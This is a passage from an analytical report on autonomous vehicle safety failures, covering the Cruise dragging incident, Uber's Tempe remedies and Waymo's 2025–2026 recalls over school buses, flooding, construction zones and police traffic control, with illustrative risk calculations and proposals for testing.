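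2. To locate the impact, it used the tracked position of the object just before contact. The pedestrian was low on the ground and largely hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in their view.
3. From this, the software concluded that the object had hit the side of the car. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a stop in the outermost lane.
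4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position and drove on to find another.

A correct judgement at either of the last two steps would probably have kept the car still. The dragging ended because of a check unrelated to pedestrians. Her body resisted the car's motion, one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software stopped the car as it would after a mechanical fault. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

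### When leaving the traffic lane does harm

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, such as a minor bump with another car, because another driver may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. A stopped robotaxi can also block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a car left in its lane has a 1% chance of being hit, and that such a crash would be as harmful as dragging someone. Pulling over is then safer whenever the chance that a person is under the car is below 1%. Across all collisions, that chance might be 0.1%, so always pulling over would be safer on average. But if the sensors detect a possible person in the collision and then lose track of them, the chance might be 50%, and pulling over would cause 50 times the expected harm of staying in the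 lane.

Cruise's developers had anticipated part of this. The specification made an exception for frontal collisions with a person, after which the car was supposed to stay put. But applying the exception depended on the location of the impact, which is hard to establish when the object is too low and too close for the sensors. Koopman adds that the final stop, or "minimal risk condition", need not carry the least possible risk. The manoeuvre leading to it has its own risks, which a check of only where the car ends up would miss.

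Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem in time. Cruise estimated afterwards that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so at that rate the chance of their having at least one such collision was between 5% and 39%.

The scenario lists in earlier sections would not have helped much either, because most of their scenarios end at the first impact. NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance included behaviour after a crash among its 12 safety topics, but the NTSB criticises it for offering little detail on how developers should achieve its goals.

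### What the remedies changed

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed how its system handled the missed scenario, along with more general parts of the design. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated one subsystem.

| Change | What it applies to | Likely effect on the original collision |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: pedestrians can have the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | People whom the software labels as pedestrians | None unless the label is also right |
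| Uber: tracking history survives a change of label | Every tracked object | A much earlier prediction that Herzberg was crossing |
| Uber: no delay, faster build-up of braking, and braking to soften an impact | Every emergency | A slower impact |
| Cruise: updated collision detection | The choice between pulling over and staying put | The car stays where it is |

The first change in the table adds the missed scenario to the list. That change alone would not have saved Herzberg, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Keeping the tracking history fixes more of the cause, and it would work equally well for a deer or someone in a wheelchair. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version contained many changes, so the result does not show which of them prevented the collision.

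Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its headquarters, so its results offer little evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

In its filing, Cruise describes the defect narrowly, as one that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise states that the updated car would have stayed still in San Francisco but does not explain how the new software locates an impact. The remedy also does not address what the car did before the impact, when it accelerated towards someone in a crosswalk and did not anticipate the Nissan's collision. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road.

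Cruise had applied a similarly specific remedy before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* covers software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. It records Cruise's conclusion that "this scenario would not recur" after an update in March 2023. That may well have been true, but the conclusion does not cover other kinds of misprediction. Another company, Zoox, recalled its robotaxis after one struggled in heavy smoke, and TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the update added smoke detection.

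An earlier Zoox recall involved a slightly different form of the same hazard. In May 2025, an electric scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle when the vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. Cruise's update was meant only for its own cars, and even a shared test scenario with a pedestrian lying in the path of a moving car would not have covered a rider lying beside a stationary one.

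### Would general requirements have been enough?

Critics of scenario lists can reply that two general requirements would have covered both collisions: the car must slow down for any unidentified object, and it must stay stopped if a person may be under it. An engineer could write both without foreseeing a woman pushing a bicycle or a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane.

Cruise could have required its car to remain still after any contact with a possible person, wherever on the car the impact was, until a human had checked. This rule would have worked despite the software's errors about the side of the impact and the edge of the lane, because the software correctly recognized that there had been a collision and that the object might be a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) similarly proposes that the car should wait for remote confirmation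 before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The wait could have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds and a side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout.

This rule would also have exceptions, such as a car that is on fire or has stopped on a railway crossing. Remote staff can order the car to move in those cases if the connection works, but nobody can undo the injuries from dragging a person. The rule's main drawback is that cars would block lanes more often after harmless contacts, such as someone slapping the side of a passing robotaxi.

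Slowing down for unidentified objects is harder to specify. In Tempe, the software labelled Herzberg "other" 5.2 seconds before impact but "vehicle" a second later. Under a literal version of the rule, the SUV would have braked gently for one second, slowed by about 2 metres per second and then carried on. The rule would have to treat an object as unidentified for some period after its label changed, and whoever writes the rule would have to choose how long. In San Francisco, the car braked for an object it could not identify, but so late that it slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

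False alarms are the other difficulty, as they were for Uber. Suppose that one in a million unidentified objects is a person about to step into the car's path, and that one in 100,000 needless brakings leads to a rear-end collision. The rule would then cause ten rear-end collisions for every pedestrian it protected. It might still be worthwhile, since most of those collisions would be minor, but a developer would have to measure the actual rates to find out. This danger led to a Cruise recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking, including for wrongly perceived risks, may increase rear-end collisions. Slowing gently from 100 metres away should cause fewer of them than braking hard from 20, which favours a rule that acts early.

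General requirements still need scenarios to check them, but testers can choose scenarios that try to make the car break the rule instead of repeating a known accident. To test the rule that the car must stay put until someone gives it permission to move, they could place a dummy in front of the car, beside it and underneath, hide all but one leg from the sensors, and load a map with the wrong lane edge. The car fails if it moves without permission, and the testers do not have to imagine how the person came to be there.

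## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

The collisions in Tempe and San Francisco each involved one car in an unusual sequence of events. Waymo's driverless taxis cover so many miles that they encounter some awkward situations thousands of times a week, and a fault in their shared software can affect several cars on the same night. Waymo made at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Because it owns the cars, Waymo usually carries out a recall by sending them new software, but it must still file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy.

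| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | Events reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar obstacles | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | New software, closure data, more remote help |
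| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving for now |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software |

These situations were foreseeable, and the May 2025 recall concerned some of the simplest. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) reports that Waymo knew of 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had been investigating since May 2024, and said that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall applied only to software older than a November 2024 release, so Waymo had replaced the faulty version six months before it filed the recall.

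### School buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a federal investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

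NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed the ADS to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature caused no known problems of this kind until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on, wrongly putting clearing the way ahead of staying stopped.

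Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all issued between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses before December, which suggests that some had other causes. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district reported a 20th on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete, and Waymo refused its request to suspend service during school hours. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

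One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on the other side of the road, then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Ranking the two aims correctly could not have prevented this, because the software acted on a false answer about the bus. Having a car wait for a human to confirm that it can move, which seemed a good safeguard after the Cruise collision, works only if the human answers correctly or the software keeps the car stopped while its cameras still show a stop arm.

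In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported violations came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The later violations show that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped a good deal. For example, if there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the 12 months after it, 60% would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, though that period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

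A rough calculation shows how long it takes to check such a fix on the road. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the fleet encountered school buses "thousands" of times a week. If that meant 2,000, the 12 citations came from about 14,000 encounters over seven weeks, or roughly one in 1,200. If the fix did nothing, Waymo would receive three or four more citations in the first two weeks and would probably notice. By the rule of three, showing that the fix had cut the citation rate tenfold would take about 35,000 encounters without a citation, or four months.

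Peña said in December 2025 that the update had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Doing better than human drivers is a low standard. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. Texas law requires every driver to stop, even if others don't.

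### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The filing describes the defect as a failure to stop on faster roads after detecting such water, so the fault was in how the software responded to water it had detected.

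Waymo does not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most water on roads is shallow. If one wet patch in a thousand is impassable, a rule to stop for every patch would cause 999 needless stops for each necessary one. A better requirement would depend on depth, which is hard to measure from above the surface. A careful driver who is unsure of the depth might watch other vehicles or turn round.

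As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD. On the day of the event, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This protects passengers before better software is ready, but it depends on predicting which roads will flood. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing the final remedy.

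### Freeway construction zones

Waymo had early warning that its cars could misread road closures. In April 2024, one of them pulled into a coned-off area by a Highway 101 ramp in San Francisco, and five others and some human drivers followed it. Staff took up to half an hour to clear the lanes. Waymo said the car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, which the company used only with a human driver at the time, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

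NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events covered by the June 2026 recall. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones because the software did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. A fix tested mainly on ramps could easily have missed this problem, because driving through a line of cones is a different manoeuvre from driving past a sign on a ramp.

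Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It does not name the other hazards or describe how the software chose its path. Passenger Elliot Slade's account in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* suggests that dense traffic may have been involved. He said that lanes were merging, with "cars all over the place", and that the taxi sped up as it went through the zone.

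The following reconstruction is therefore an inference, with invented numbers. Suppose a lorry is merging into the open lane, and the planner puts the chance of contact over the next few seconds at 0.5%. The closed lane is empty, so the chance of contact there is only 0.1%. The planner minimises

cost = 1,000 × chance of contact + penalty × chance that the lane is closed.

| Penalty for a closed lane | Software's estimate that it is closed | Cost of open lane | Cost of closed lane | Choice |
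|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 5 | 4 | Closed lane |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 11 | Open lane |
| 10 | 30% | 5 | 4 | Closed lane |

The top row describes a wrong priority and the bottom row describes a recognition error, though the filing allows for a combination of the two. A strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first would not help, because the planner would still choose the lane with the lower chance of contact.

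Road crews put out cones to keep drivers away from dangers they cannot see yet, but the planner in this example mistakenly judges the closed lane only by what is in it now. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. If workers are half a kilometre further on, a planner that looks five seconds ahead rates the closed lane favourably because it is empty.

Waymo's remedy changed how its cars recognize construction zones and how much priority they give them. The updated cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which should help when the software is unsure. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. The closure information can keep a car off a closed ramp even if the car misreads the sign, but it can't help when a crew closes a lane without notice. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

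### The California ban and the November recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported.

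The Highway Patrol vehicles were running a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that others can clear debris or a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls not knowing the term when first encountering one in California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly used the shoulder. Of the situations in these recalls, this one is the most likely to have been missing from a developer's list, although a general rule against overtaking police vehicles with flashing lights in moving traffic would have covered it.

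Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One, over closed lanes, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo did not yet have a software remedy, so the cars stay off freeways. California will lift its ban only once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

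The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the fullest account. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

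The software apparently applied the instruction only while the officer was in view. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Engineers can write the missing requirement with temporal logic's "until" operator, so that the car must stay stopped until the officer signals it to go. They also have to specify what the car does if the officer leaves for good, since it would otherwise wait forever.

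### Where the failures lay

The filings and official accounts settle some of the diagnoses, and others have to be inferred from what happened.

| Failure | Most likely fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Priority between two aims, exposed by a change in prediction | Waymo's filing |
| School bus, 12 January | Wrong answer about the bus's signals | NTSB's preliminary account |
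| Flooded road | Required response too weak | Waymo's filing, partly inferred |
| Phoenix ramps | Perception of closure signs | Waymo's filing |
| Bay Area lanes, May | Priority, perception or both | Waymo's filing |
| Freeway lanes, autumn | Incomplete fix, and a test that did not reveal it | Inferred from the repeat incidents |
| Officer out of view | Requirement that did not last long enough | Inferred from press accounts |

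Testing more variations of each scenario might have exposed these faults. A longer list of scenarios would not have, because Waymo's engineers had already written software for school buses, and the flooded car had detected the water. For school buses, testers could vary how long the bus stays, whether other cars pass it, and whether the waiting car seems to block its way. They would also have to repeat old tests after every change, because the August release broke behaviour that had apparently worked before.

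Engineers naturally test a fix on the events that prompted it, but an update that handles all seven Bay Area recordings may still fail on cones with wider gaps, in rain or at the end of a closure. Waymo could test for this by withholding some recorded events from the engineers who write the fix, and by having other staff build closures unlike any in the recordings.

### The fleet's crash record

During these recalls, Waymo continued to report that its cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.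 By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo's fleet had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. At two million miles a week, it would have passed 200 million by mid-2026, and it has probably driven more because it has grown. This growth explains why accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the falling rate from an analysis of federal data.

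A reduction of 90% or more over such a distance is too large to be due to chance, but its size depends on the rate for human drivers used for comparison. That rate should come from the same streets and times of day, and count the same kinds of crash. People often do not report minor crashes, while Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA. This difference affects counts of serious injuries less than counts of minor damage.

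Waymo's driving record is still too short to show much about deaths. At the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles, with an 11% chance of causing none. The record is also weak evidence about freeway safety. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways only in November 2025, so the figures it published a month later must come almost entirely from other roads.

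Waymo also compares itself with a human driver in individual collisions. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If Waymo used NIEON, which starts the simulated human at the ADS's own speed, the comparison cannot show whether 17 mph was too fast.

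If the car had begun to brake at the same point and equally hard, but from just under 16 mph instead of 17 mph, it would have stopped before it reached the child. Under constant braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 16². NHTSA (2026) notes that the collision happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation includes how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

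### How a safer fleet can keep breaking rules

A crash rate averages over every situation a fleet meets, so it mostly reflects the common ones. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a school bus, and an ADS has the following record over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| At school buses | 1 | 10 |
| Everywhere else | 99 | 10 |
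| Total | 100 | 20 |

In a hypothetical example, an ADS has a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, matching the reduction Waymo claimed in December 2025, but is ten times as dangerous at school buses. No Waymo car is known to have hit anyone while passing a school bus. The example shows only that an ADS can reduce injury crashes overall while putting children at bus stops at greater risk.

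Most violations also end without a crash, so they never enter the crash statistics. Waymo noted in its filing that none of the illegal passes linked to the fault caused a collision and that the cars' sensors kept working. But 12 passes without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 22% per pass. Working sensors are also less reassuring near a bus, because a bus can hide a child, as an SUV did in Santa Monica. The law requires drivers to stop so that nobody's safety depends on how quickly a driver reacts.

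Because Waymo's cars share software, many can make the same mistake at around the same time, a risk that an average doesn't show. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, and one who enters a construction zone by accident is usually the only one there, whereas seven Waymo cars did so in one day. If a crew has planned for one stray vehicle, a second and third arriving while it deals with the first could do much more harm. But Waymo can update the whole fleet within days, which is impossible with human drivers.

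The strongest defence of judging by averages is that human drivers would replace the cars if they were taken off the road. If Waymo's figures are right, suspending the whole service over school buses would probably injure more people than it protected. But regulators rarely have to choose between a full suspension and no action. Austin's school district asked for a pause of about eight hours on school days, and California closed only the freeways. Restrictions like these keep most of the benefit while the company fixes the specific fault.

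### Emergency scenes and citywide disruption

First responders have a similar complaint, which crash statistics do not capture. In July 2026, NHTSA published a letter to developers from its head, Jonathan Morrison, about a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for a hazard in a system with no broken parts. He rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of that month to hear their solutions.

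A requirement to keep clear of emergency crews can conflict with other good rules. A car that stops when unsure protects the people in front of it, but may block the entrance to a fire station. The school bus fault shows what can happen when software has the opposite problem and gives too much weight to getting out of the way. Testers therefore need scenes where both rules apply, such as an ambulance approaching from behind while a school bus is loading in front.

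Some disruptions involve the whole fleet at once. During power cuts in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in San Francisco traffic and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. The cars also disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. A scenario with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem, because a single car that waits a minute for advice does little harm.

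How long a car waits for remote help can depend on how many other cars need it. If 1,000 cars each send remote staff one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask 20 questions an hour, the work needs 167 people, and a team of 20 could answer only 12% of the questions. Testing for such a power cut means simulating the fleet, the remote staff and the phone network together, and checking that no car blocks a lane for longer than a set limit.
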